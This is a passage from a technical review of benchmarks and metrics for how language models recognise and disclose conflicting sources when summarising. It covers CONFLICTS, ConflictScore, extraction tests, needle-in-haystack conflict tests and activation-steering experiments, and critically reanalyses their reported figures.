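Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 "decision models", which give a probability for each category instead of writing text. They scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, and most did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at a small fraction of its cost. This makes it more practical to check every request for conflicts before summarising. However, splitting the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether all the answers could be correct, made all of the models worse. One model answered yes to that question almost as readily for contested topics as for complementary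 information, and labelled 89 of 102 contested queries as complementary. A summariser that made this mistake would merge opposing views into one account.

Removing the publication dates did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues think models recognise old sources from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". If so, a model could fail to recognise that a page is outdated if the page states an old bridge toll as current, even when the prompt includes its date.

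### One false source among several

Because CONFLICTS lacks misinformation, Khatri and colleagues created some. They took 96 queries without a conflict and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite one search result for each so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. The models then labelled the original and altered versions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered cases as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. It put 71.9% of the altered cases into a category other than "no conflict", so it often detected a difference without identifying the cause. But it also put 25.0% of the originals into one of those categories, although the annotators had found no conflict in them. Some of those errors would be harmless, because calling the results complementary only leads to a fuller answer, but calling them contested could produce needless hedging.

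This test is closer to a real search than LogicSumm's pairs, because the false document is one of about nine. But it covers only one kind of error, a wrong answer inserted into a single page. If several websites had copied the same wrong date, a model could no longer rely on the answer most pages give.

### Adding queries that the documents cannot answer

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combined the five categories with a test of abstention. Its benchmark has 736 examples with about five documents each. Web searches supplied the documents for 508. Another 100 came mainly from old and new versions of Wikipedia pages and were chosen to add kinds of disagreement that a web search rarely finds. In the remaining 128, the documents do not contain enough evidence for an answer, so the model should refuse. The benchmark includes 37 cases of misinformation.

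Mishra and colleagues use the same category names as CONFLICTS but require different responses for some of them. For misinformation, CONFLICTS requires the model to disregard the false source, while Mishra and colleagues require it to correct the claim and briefly explain why it is wrong. They also require the model to point out outdated sources, which is optional in CONFLICTS. An answer that gives only the correct *Prison Break* date would therefore pass CONFLICTS but could fail their test. For a summary, the stricter rule seems better, because a reader who later comes across the false source will know that the summariser considered it.

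The main result is how well models refused unanswerable queries, scored with F1. With a long, detailed prompt, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, refused 81 of the 128 unanswerable queries and about 169 of the 608 answerable ones. Its recall was 81 ÷ 128 = 0.63 and its precision was 81 ÷ 250 = 0.32, so its F1 was 0.43. No untrained model scored higher with any of the study's three main prompts, though untrained Mistral-7B reached 0.53 with a separate prompt that included worked examples. With a 40-word prompt, the four models tested refused almost nothing.

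Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to write notes before answering. The notes record whether each document supports an answer and what kind of disagreement there is. Refusal F1 rose to at least 0.83 for every model, even with the short prompt. With the long prompt, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B refused 123 of the unanswerable queries and 19 of the answerable ones.

Training on the final answers alone, without the notes, produced much of this improvement. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal F1 with the short prompt from 0.02 to 0.80, and adding the notes raised the score to 0.93. The training and test refusals came from the same earlier dataset, so the models may also have learned to recognise its documents. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the answerable queries that trained models wrongly refused tended to have fewer supporting documents.

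The gains in handling disagreement were smaller and less certain. Training raised the share of responses that showed the required behaviour in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the short prompt, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 74% to 80% and Qwen2.5-7B from 74% to 77%. But the three language models that jointly judged these responses agreed with people only 74.5% of the time, or 0.41 after correction for chance. On misinformation the corrected figure was 0.15, barely better than chance. Human reviewers agreed with one another much more often, with corrected figures of 0.67 overall and 0.73 on misinformation, so the rules themselves explain only part of the judges' disagreement with people.

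Giving the trained models the true category raised their behaviour score by an average of only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 24 for the untrained models in CONFLICTS. One likely reason is that training had already taught the trained models which response goes with each category. The different judges and rules could also explain some of the gap.

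## ConflictScore: counting one-sided claims in written reports

CONFLICTS gives each response a single verdict. That works for short answers, but a report of several paragraphs may describe one disagreement fairly and take sides on another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check a report claim by claim and count the claims that some source documents support and others contradict. (Siyi Liu, the first author, did not work on LogicSumm.)

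### Why a one-sided claim can pass

Earlier measures of accuracy also split a text into claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. They assumed that the source does not contradict itself, which is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies and partly why they chose them.

The assumption fails when the source is a set of search results that disagree. A measure that treats them as one body of evidence passes a claim if any document supports it, as DiverseSumm's faithfulness score does. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response with six claims. At least one document supports each claim, so the older method would give the response a perfect score of 1.00, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

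Some measures do count such claims as failures, but don't separate them from other failures. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) calls a claim inconclusive if some search results support a part of it and others contradict the same part, but then merges inconclusive and contradicted claims into one "unsupported" category. This made little difference in its data, where annotators found conflicting evidence for only 7 of 320 claims. The prompt for direct verification in *ElementCheck* (2026) likewise puts contested claims under "not enough evidence", together with claims that the search results cannot verify.

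*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. The system checks one given claim at a time, whereas ConflictScore combines the results for a whole report.

### From report to score

ConflictScore has three steps:

1. A language model splits the report into claims.
2. A language model compares each claim with each document separately, and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
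3. Software combines these labels into two scores, called ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) and ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R).

The scores are:

CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document ÷ all claims

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. For example, Document A gives 2019 as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, and Document B gives 2021. If a report's only claim is "The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019", Document A supports it and Document B contradicts it. The claim is conflicted, so CS-C is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 and CS-R is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50.

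Now suppose the report says "Sources disagree about whether the Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 or 2021". A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. Document A supports the 2019 part and Document B the 2021 part. The claim has two supporting documents and none against it, so both scores are 0. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that a report would benefit from acknowledging a disagreement.

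CS-R also reflects how the documents divide. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers that the internet protocol IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor, IPv4. One document supports this answer and five contradict it, so CS-R is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. If five supported it and one contradicted it, CS-R would be 0.17, but CS-C would be 1.00 in both cases.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the report disclosed a conflict. If the bridge report left out the opening date and mentioned only the two lanes of traffic, it would score 0 on both measures, whereas DiverseSumm's coverage score would detect the omission. Adding uncontested facts also lowers the scores. "The bridge opened in 2019. It carries two lanes of traffic" has a CS-C of 0.50, although its treatment of the date is as one-sided as before. If the report gave 2015, which both documents contradict, CS-C would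 be 0 because neither document supports the claim, but CS-R would reflect the error with a score of 1.00.

### How well the labels match

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench to check whether a language model could tell conflicted claims from others. It has 2,293 cases, each consisting of a claim and a set of documents, which they adapted from existing collections. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.90, giving an F1 of 0.94. The accuracy varied by collection:

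| Collection | Source of the conflict | Cases | Accuracy when there is a conflict | Accuracy when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Passages altered to contradict the originals | 798 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MacNoise | Passages altered to give a wrong answer | 410 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AmbigDocs | Documents about different things with the same name | 651 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| ConflictingQA | Web pages that take opposite sides | 434 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

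Most of the cases without a conflict are easy because, in the first three collections, Liu and colleagues combined a supporting document with two random documents about other questions. Only the 79 from ConflictingQA consist of real web pages on the same subject, and the judge wrongly reported a conflict in 13 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 23, even though its overall F1 was also 0.94. These errors matter because the report-writing test uses documents from ConflictingQA.

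The researchers examined 50 of the roughly 150 errors and concluded that 28 came from faulty labels in the original collections, including outdated answers. In another 11, a document contradicted itself. For example, one passage suggests that cats may read human emotions but concludes that no scientific evidence supports this. The remaining errors were six mistakes in reasoning and five confusions between people or things.

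If faulty labels were equally common among all the errors, the judge's true accuracy would be about 97%, not the reported 93%. However, the researchers looked only at cases where the judge and the label disagreed, so cases where both were wrong in the same way still count as correct.

A small error rate per document can produce a large error rate per claim, because a single contradicting document makes a supported claim conflicted. Suppose one document supports a claim and eight others are irrelevant. If the judge mistakes an irrelevant document for a contradicting one 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22% of such claims as conflicted. In one labelling error that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, the judge correctly reasoned that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day but gave "supported" as its verdict.

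ConflictBench also tests only the second step, because its claims are already separate. Many of them are simple statements made from a question. Liu and colleagues do not measure how well models split a report into claims, saying only that current models are largely reliable at it.

### Reports on 100 contested topics

For the report-writing test, Liu and colleagues took 100 cases with conflicting documents from ConflictingQA, a dataset Wan, Wallace and Klein built for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and kept a page only if two language models agreed on which side it took. The version they used to test Llama 2 had about nine passages per question.

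Liu and colleagues extracted the main subject of each question and asked for a report about it of up to three paragraphs. They used three prompts:

- The plain prompt asks for a concise report and does not mention disagreement.
- The "balanced" prompt tells the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge possible conflicts.
- The "super-balanced" prompt adds detailed rules. The model should avoid definite claims unless several documents agree, attribute information to its source where relevant and acknowledge opposing views.

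These are the average scores:

| Model | Prompt | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Plain | 0.513 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Balanced | 0.504 | 0.142 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Super-balanced | 0.502 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | Plain | 0.527 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | Balanced | 0.510 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | Super-balanced | 0.512 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain | 0.539 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-32B | Balanced | 0.520 | 0.164 |
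| Qwen3-32B | Super-balanced | 0.558 | 0.185 |

About half of the claims were conflicted under every prompt. The detailed rules lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C by only 0.011, or about one claim in 90. The milder instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's CS-C, but the detailed rules raised it above its score with the plain prompt.

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If CS-C had a standard deviation of 0.25 across reports, the standard error of each average would be 0.025, which is larger than most of the changes in the table. Comparing reports on the same topic would be a more sensitive test, but it would require the score for each report.

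The two measures together suggest that the conflicted claims mostly agreed with the majority of the relevant documents. For GPT-5.4-Mini with the plain prompt, dividing CS-R by CS-C gives 0.146 ÷ 0.513 = 0.28. This means that, on average, roughly 28% of the relevant documents contradicted a conflicted claim, or about two against it for every five in favour. This is an upper estimate, because claims that every relevant document contradicts also add to CS-R.

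A CS-C of 0.50 is hard to judge because the test includes no reports known to be balanced. If careful human writers scored 0.10 with the same documents, the models would have a serious problem, but a human score of 0.45 would mean that the measure itself was seriously flawed.

### When giving both sides raises the score

In an unfinished post from March 2026, also titled *ConflictScore*, Siyi Liu interprets the results as showing that models often take only one position even when told to hedge. The paper also says that models frequently commit to one side, but suggests that the detailed prompt may have produced sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". When such a sentence is split into separate claims, each half takes one side and can count as conflicted, even if the whole report is balanced.

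This could make a balanced report look worse than a one-sided one. Suppose seven documents say that the Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 and two say 2021:

| What the report says | How the claims are split | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 2019. | One claim | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Seven sources give 2019 and two give 2021. | One claim | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Seven sources give 2019 and two give 2021. | Two claims, one for each year | 1.00 | 0.50 |

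The last row assumes that the judge ignores the attribution and checks only the years. Seven documents then contradict the claim about 2021, and two contradict the claim about 2019. The average of 7 ÷ 9 and 2 ÷ 9 is 0.50, more than twice the CS-R of the report that omits 2021.

The prompts make this plausible. The splitting prompt includes an instruction to list each separate claim, but none to keep the two sides of a disagreement together. The labelling prompt has no instructions for attributed claims. Strictly speaking, a document that gives 2021 does not contradict the statement that another document gives 2019. But the labelling prompt does include an instruction to look for incompatible dates and other details, so the judge could easily label the document as contradicting.

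Qwen3-32B's results also fit this explanation, since its CS-C and CS-R both rose with the prompt that asked for attribution and fell with the one that did not. But the two GPT models' scores barely changed with the same instruction to attribute. The explanation also doesn't account for why the milder prompt helped so little, unless models wrote many separate claims when following that prompt too. Liu and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it.

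One way to test this would be to merge related claims, which Liu and colleagues suggest as an option for future users, and score the same reports again. If Qwen3-32B's score fell sharply, the splitting was largely responsible for the original score. The researchers did compare their rule on partial support with a stricter one on 100 ConflictBench cases, and both gave an F1 of 0.94. However, that rule matters most for claims that contain both sides of a disagreement, and few ConflictBench claims do.

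Splitting a sentence into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. A model could extract one claim for each state, but it could also extract "California exists". They also show how splitting can remove context that affects the verdict. If a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles becomes "John Smith supports government regulations", evidence that Smith opposes regulating healthcare would seem to refute the claim.

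Their solution is to restore the missing context and see whether the verdict changes. A tester could apply this to ConflictScore by comparing the labels for "The bridge opened in 2019" and "Document A reports that the bridge opened in 2019". If Document B contradicts only the first claim, removing the attribution created the conflict.

Treating attributions as facts about what a source says would prevent this. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats them this way in its prompt, even when the reported statement is speculative. But the approach has the opposite weakness, since a report could say "Document A gives 2019", never mention Document B and still avoid a conflict because the attribution is true.

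Judging the report as a whole avoids the problem of splitting sentences into opposing claims. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a judging prompt to check whether the sources substantively conflict and whether the system acknowledged the conflict. Acknowledgement counts even if the attribution is incomplete, and a difference in detail does not count as a conflict. "A reports X; B reports Y" would probably pass, but so might a long report that mentions one disagreement and ignores several others.

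In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split answers into statements but then judge each answer as a whole. They count an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side. In August 2025, they tested public search and research systems on 168 such questions. Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of them, and GPT-5's deep research mode did so for 54.7%, even though GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements.

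These results suggest that one-sided reports are a real problem, not just a product of how ConflictScore splits claims. But some of the questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, so the systems may have been following the question's slant. The one-sidedness score also does not measure whether the retrieved documents contained both sides.

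### Unequal sources and the cost of checking

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight. If nine reliable pages give the correct date and one unreliable blog gives another, ConflictScore still counts the claim as conflicted in a report that states only the correct date, although CONFLICTS would require that answer. Identifying the kind of disagreement first helped models in CONFLICTS, and it could also help a scorer decide which conflicts a report needs to mention.

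Documents about different things with the same name cause a similar problem, because ConflictBench treats such cases from AmbigDocs as conflicts. If there were two Harrow Bridges, a report could avoid the penalty by saying so, but it should not have to describe both if the user asked about a particular one.

Checking every claim against every document is also slow. A report with 20 claims and nine documents requires 180 comparisons. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 on ConflictBench took about six hours, or 9.7 seconds per case, and each case has only one claim. At that rate, a report with 20 claims would take over three minutes.

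Liu and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the computation needed. The first is to check only the most important claims. The second is to give the judge all the documents at once, but this often lowers accuracy because models merge or overlook contradictory details. The third is to treat the whole response as one claim. That would keep "A reports X; B reports Y" together, but under the rule on partial support, a document that supported any sentence in the report could count as supporting all of it.

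### Giving the conflicts back to the model

ConflictScore can also help a model revise its answer. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods, with two possible answers to each. A model first answered using ten search results. If ConflictScore found a conflict, the model received the details and answered again. The control was a single answer with a prompt that warned about contradictions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

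| Model | Search results only | With a warning | With the detected conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Where ConflictScore detected a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 correct ones to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 correct ones to wrong ones. In one of these changes, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. When gpt-oss-20b assessed the documents' trustworthiness before answering, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

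The control does not isolate the effect of the detected conflicts, because the model answered only once. The revision prompt gave it a second attempt, told it that its first answer had a problem and asked it to consider which sources were most reliable. A better control would use the same revision prompt without the list of conflicting documents. The test also requires the model to choose one of two answers, so it measures whether the feedback improves accuracy, not whether it leads to more balanced reports.

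## Recognising a conflict when asked and reporting it unasked

In the ConflictScore test, reports stayed one-sided even when the prompt asked for balance. The score does not show why. Suppose the user's note says that the Harrow Bridge opened in 2019, Document B gives 2021, and the summary gives only 2019. There are three possible explanations:

- The model did not find the pair. The two sentences could be thousands of words apart, and nothing in the prompt links them.
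- The model found both sentences but did not recognise that the years conflict.
- The model recognised the conflict but did not mention it.

A conflict reaches the reader only if the model succeeds at all three stages:

share disclosed = share found × share of those recognised × share of those mentioned

If a model finds 80% of conflicts, recognises 90% of the ones it finds and mentions 30% of the ones it recognises, it discloses 22% of all conflicts (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.30). Perfect recognition would raise this only to 24%, while mentioning every recognised conflict would raise it to 72%. LogicSumm prompted the model to compare two short texts, so its low conflict scores mainly reflect recognition. Other tests are more informative about whether models find and mention conflicts.

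### Extracting conflicts from two full accounts

The Overlap-Unique-Conflict test, which Hossain and Karmaker published in September 2026, measures whether a model can find and recognise conflicts. The model receives two accounts of the same subject, with no question or claim to guide its search. It must copy out every pair of statements that overlaps, every pair that conflicts, and every statement that appears in only one account.

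The test has 22,558 pairs of accounts. Some are news articles about the same disaster, accident or attack, and others are political articles. The largest group, 45% of the pairs, consists of peer reviews in which two reviewers reached different verdicts on a scientific paper. Half of the conflicts come from these reviews, so many of the conflicts are probably differences of opinion rather than fact.

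Language models did most of the labelling:

1. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-Medium-3.5 each listed the overlapping and conflicting pairs, and the researchers combined the lists.
2. Those two models and Llama-3.3-70B voted on each candidate, and a majority decided.
3. GPT-4.1-mini listed the statements found in only one account.
4. Software removed any of these that closely matched a statement in an overlapping or conflicting pair.

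The researchers dropped pairs of accounts that had no overlap or no conflict left. Every remaining case therefore contains a conflict, so the test cannot show how often a model reports one between accounts that agree. On average, two accounts have eight overlaps, two conflicts and 39 unique statements. (The abstract mentions about 140,000 labelled items, but the paper's own counts add up to 1.1 million.)

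People checked the labels in two ways. Three annotators judged the labels for 120 pairs of accounts and agreed with 83% of the conflict labels. For another 100 pairs, one annotator listed everything from scratch. The automatic list had 177 conflicts and the annotator's had 182, with 168 on both, which gives an F1 of 94%. That is surprisingly high for two separately made lists, since only identical wording counted as a match. It is also hard to reconcile with the 83% agreement in the first check, though the accounts in that check had nearly six conflicts each and may have been unusually difficult.

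To score a model's answer, software compares each extracted pair with the labelled pairs. A pair matches only if both its statements have a ROUGE-L above 0.6 with their counterparts, and each labelled pair can be matched only once. The score is the average F1 over the pairs of accounts. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the best model's conflict score by only 4 percentage points, so the results do not depend much on how loosely the software matches wording.

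The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 48.6% on conflicts, 61.1% on overlaps, and 75.6% and 76.8% on the statements unique to each account. The test covered 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters and no closed frontier models, so these scores don't establish an upper limit for current systems.

The high scores on unique statements are less impressive than they look. The accounts average about 33 sentences, of which 19 or 20 are unique if each statement is one sentence. A program that listed every sentence as unique would have perfect recall, a precision of about 0.6 and an F1 of about 74%, almost as high as Gemma-4-31B's. The same method would fail for conflicts, because two accounts of 33 sentences can form 1,089 pairs, and only about two of those pairs conflict.

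### Supplying the sentences

Hossain and Karmaker then made the task easier in two stages for five of the models. In one version, the model received all the statements that belonged to some conflict and only had to match them up. In the other, it received a single pair of statements and had to decide whether they conflicted. These are the F1 scores for conflicts:

| Model | One pair supplied | Relevant statements supplied | Full accounts |
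|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 58.9 | 45.3 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1 | 46.5 | 18.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5 | 79.4 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 74.9 | 48.6 |

On conflicts, Gemma-4-31B lost 12 percentage points when it had to match the statements and another 26 when it had to find them in the full accounts. On overlaps, it lost 22 points in matching and 7 in finding. Matching is easier for conflicts because there are usually only one or two, which leaves few ways to pair the statements.

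Hossain and Karmaker conclude that models struggle mainly with finding and pairing the statements rather than with recognising how they relate. The table supports this for the larger models. The two smallest models also had trouble recognising conflicts, since they did little better on single pairs than guessing, which would score about 50% if half of the pairs conflicted.

The columns are not fully comparable, however, because a small error rate matters far more in a full search. A model that wrongly saw a conflict in just 1% of the 1,089 possible pairs would make about 11 false reports for every two real conflicts. According to the paper, models often found the right pairs but added many wrong ones, especially for conflicts. Some of the loss in the last column therefore comes from imperfect recognition, repeated over hundreds of pairs.

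An analysis of 300 of Gemma-4-31B's errors across all four tasks also found both kinds of failure. In 21.7% of them, the model missed a statement or pair. In another 21.7%, it chose statements on a similar subject that lacked the required relation. In only 5.7% did it find the right pair but name the wrong relation. Many of the other errors were inexact copies, which would matter little in a summary.

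Search software has trouble finding conflicting statements too. The researchers used an embedding model to look up the most similar sentences in the other account. The matching sentence ranked first for 63% of overlaps but only 37% of conflicts, so a summariser that checked only the most similar sentence would miss most conflicts. The match was in the top five for 92% of overlaps and 80% of conflicts. Adeola's near-copies with one altered fact were very easy to find by similarity, but real conflicts are often worded quite differently.

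Prompting the models to write out the comparison step by step helped some of them. Qwen-3-32B's conflict score rose from 31.6% to 44.1% and OLMo-3.1-32B's from 16.1% to 35.5%, but Gemma-4-31B's fell slightly. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning after a pilot in which it produced very long outputs without improving the results.

Fine-tuning helped more. Hossain and Karmaker fine-tuned small models on 16,916 of the labelled pairs of accounts. Qwen-3-8B's conflict score rose from 22.7% with its best prompt to 50.8%, just above that of the much larger Gemma-4-31B, which was not fine-tuned. Its overlap score rose from 40.7% to 60.0%, and its scores on unique statements rose by 16 and 17 percentage points. Training on a quarter of the data was enough to raise the conflict score to 47.9%.

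Since the same models labelled the training and test data, some of this gain may come from learning what those models tend to call a conflict and where they mark the start and end of a statement. Even with this possible advantage, half of the gap remains. The labelling procedure may better show what is possible. If the 94% match with the human list is sound, having two models propose conflicts and three vote on them works far better than asking one model to do everything in one step.

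A contradicting passage can change a model's answer without the model reporting the conflict, so failure to find the conflicting passages cannot explain every omission. On one set of questions used by Park and Lee, GPT-4o mini flagged 11.5% of the planted conflicts when told to look for them. With an ordinary prompt, it switched to the planted wrong answer on 16.1% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it had clearly found the planted passage in those cases.

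### Two names in a long text

*Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) uses its title term for an answer that follows one part of the supplied text and ignores another part that contradicts it. This differs from hallucination in the usual sense because part of the text does support the answer.

*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) tested whether models report a conflict unasked by adding three incompatible statements to about 5,000 words from Wikipedia. In one version, the statements gave three different capitals for an invented country, Xaltruvia. The prompt consisted of the text, the question "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" and the word "Answer:". It did not mention conflicts, but the model was free to report one.

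Across ten small and mid-sized models, an average of 82.6% of replies gave a single answer, 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% declined or expressed uncertainty. In a pilot with 50 texts, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers left them out of the full test, partly to save money, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest models of the time.

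When a model did choose a name, repetition had a large effect. In the eight open models, the odds of choosing a name that appeared five times were between 2 and 63 times the odds for a name that appeared once. If several websites had copied a wrong opening year for the Harrow Bridge, a summariser with this bias would probably repeat the error.

A later test used more realistic texts. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) combined up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words in total, and added conflicting passing mentions of the same person to two of them. Shorter versions had about 1,000 words. One article might quote John Delcroft, "the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax" (an invented band), while another gave the vocalist's surname as Quellman. Each set of articles was in one or two of five languages.

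The prompt asked who the vocalist was and ended with "Answer with only the full name". Under that instruction, 12 models almost never gave both names. The researchers then removed the instruction and repeated the test with two of the models. The table shows how many of 3,000 answers contained both names, combining the paper's results for texts in one language and in two:

| Model | Length of text | With the instruction | Without it |
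|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

For GPT-5.2, removing one sentence from the prompt raised the share of answers with both names from almost zero to 37%. The texts stayed the same, so in those cases the model could find both names, and the removed instruction had kept one of them out of the answer. This is direct evidence of a failure to mention the other name. Giving one name is hardly a fault when the user asks for only a name, but a request for a one-sentence summary could have a similar effect without the user intending it.

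The other 63% of GPT-5.2's answers still gave only one name, and the test does not show why. The model may have stopped at the first match, or noticed both names and picked one because the question implies a single vocalist. GPT-5-nano probably failed partly because it had trouble finding the second name, since its share of answers with both names fell from 12% to 0.4% in the longer texts. It still found one name in nearly every case.

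GPT-4o noticed the contradictions in the 2025 pilot, while the newer GPT-5.2 missed or omitted most of those in the news articles. This may be partly because the 2025 texts had three separate statements, sometimes side by side, whereas the news articles mention each name in a sentence about something else. Östling and Kurfalı also set the models' reasoning to its lowest level. They cite tests by Lovering and colleagues in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them and given room to reason.

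Language also affected which name the model chose. The researchers swapped the languages of the two mentions to test whether the model was following the name or the language. With the longest texts, GPT-5-mini chose the name in the English article over the one in the Russian article both before and after the swap in 93 comparisons, and chose the name in the Russian article both times in only 4. The paper concludes that language determines the choice in less than 10% of cases, but it appears to divide by 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten language pairs. Each pair has only 120, so for English and Russian, language determined the choice in 97 of 120 cases, or 81%. A summary of English and Russian reports could therefore systematically leave out the Russian version.

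### Evidence from inside the model

A model's answer cannot show whether the model noticed a conflict that it left out. Kurfalı lists three untested possibilities: the model never represents the conflict internally, it represents the conflict early and then loses it, or something such as repetition overrides it.

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) looked for evidence inside two very small open models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. Each prompt contained a question and two documents with incompatible answers. One question asked when the first Pokémon game came out, and the documents gave 1996 and 1989.

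When the prompt told Qwen to report any conflict between the documents, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In 22.4%, it reported the conflict without taking a side. With the researchers' basic prompt, it acknowledged the conflict in 10.9% of answers. But that prompt told Qwen to resolve any conflict with known facts, which may have encouraged it to choose a side.

As a model processes text, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. Assefa and Cho averaged these lists over answers that followed the first document, then over answers that followed the second, and subtracted one average from the other:

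direction = average state when following Document 2 − average state when following Document 1

They could then measure how far a new answer lay along this direction. 99% of the time, an answer from the second document scored higher than one from the first. They took the measurement while the model was writing its answer, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds.

Changing Qwen's internal state gives stronger evidence. Without any change, Qwen followed the second document in 51.5% of cases. Adding a multiple of the direction raised this to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered this to 32.2%. Adding a random direction made almost no difference. The direction therefore influences which document the model follows.

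To check whether the model registers the disagreement, Assefa and Cho measured related activity in a small set of neurons for 100 questions. The activity was stronger when the two documents contradicted each other than when the second repeated or paraphrased the first, or when there was only one document. This also held for questions the model could not answer without the documents. So the contradiction affects the model's internal processing. But these neurons track the choice between two answers, and there is no such choice when the documents agree. The stronger activity could reflect competition between "1996" and "1989" without the model representing that the documents disagree.

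Assefa and Cho found a direction associated with reporting a conflict, separate from the one for choosing a document. It was clearest in a later layer, just before the model began its answer, and it predicted the outcome less reliably than the document-choice direction. In 109 answers, Qwen had given only one side despite the instruction to report conflicts. Adding the reporting direction made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Also adding a direction that discouraged it from settling on one side raised this to 46, or 42%.

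In the Pokémon case, Qwen originally answered "1989". After the change, it said the documents gave conflicting dates and correctly attributed 1996 and 1989 to them. The added numbers contain nothing about Pokémon, so the model must have taken both dates from the documents. In cases like this, the model was able to find the conflicting pair but did not report it without the change. Applying the same change when the documents agree would show whether the change reveals conflicts the model had already recognised or just makes the model look for one.

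With the change, 56 of the 109 answers still gave only one side, and any of the three failures could be involved. The disclosure experiment also tested only Qwen, which is very small by current standards, and larger models may handle conflicts differently.

### Asking the same model both ways

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied conflicting instructions, which offer a parallel to conflicting documents but not direct evidence about them. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. While carrying out ordinary tasks in those roles, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses, hinted at some tension in another 36%, and did not mention it in 42%.

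This comparison uses the same models and the same conflicts, so it separates reporting a conflict from recognising one better than most of the document tests do. However, every pair of roles was opposed, so a model that tended to call any two roles incompatible would do well on the direct question even if it couldn't tell opposed roles from compatible ones.

None of the document tests here measures finding a conflict, recognising it and mentioning it with the same model and texts. Hossain and Karmaker's test comes closest for the first two, but its models never write a summary. Adding three prompts, each in a separate conversation, would cover all three steps. One would ask for an ordinary summary of both accounts, another would ask whether the accounts conflict and where, and the last would supply only the two conflicting sentences and ask whether they conflict.

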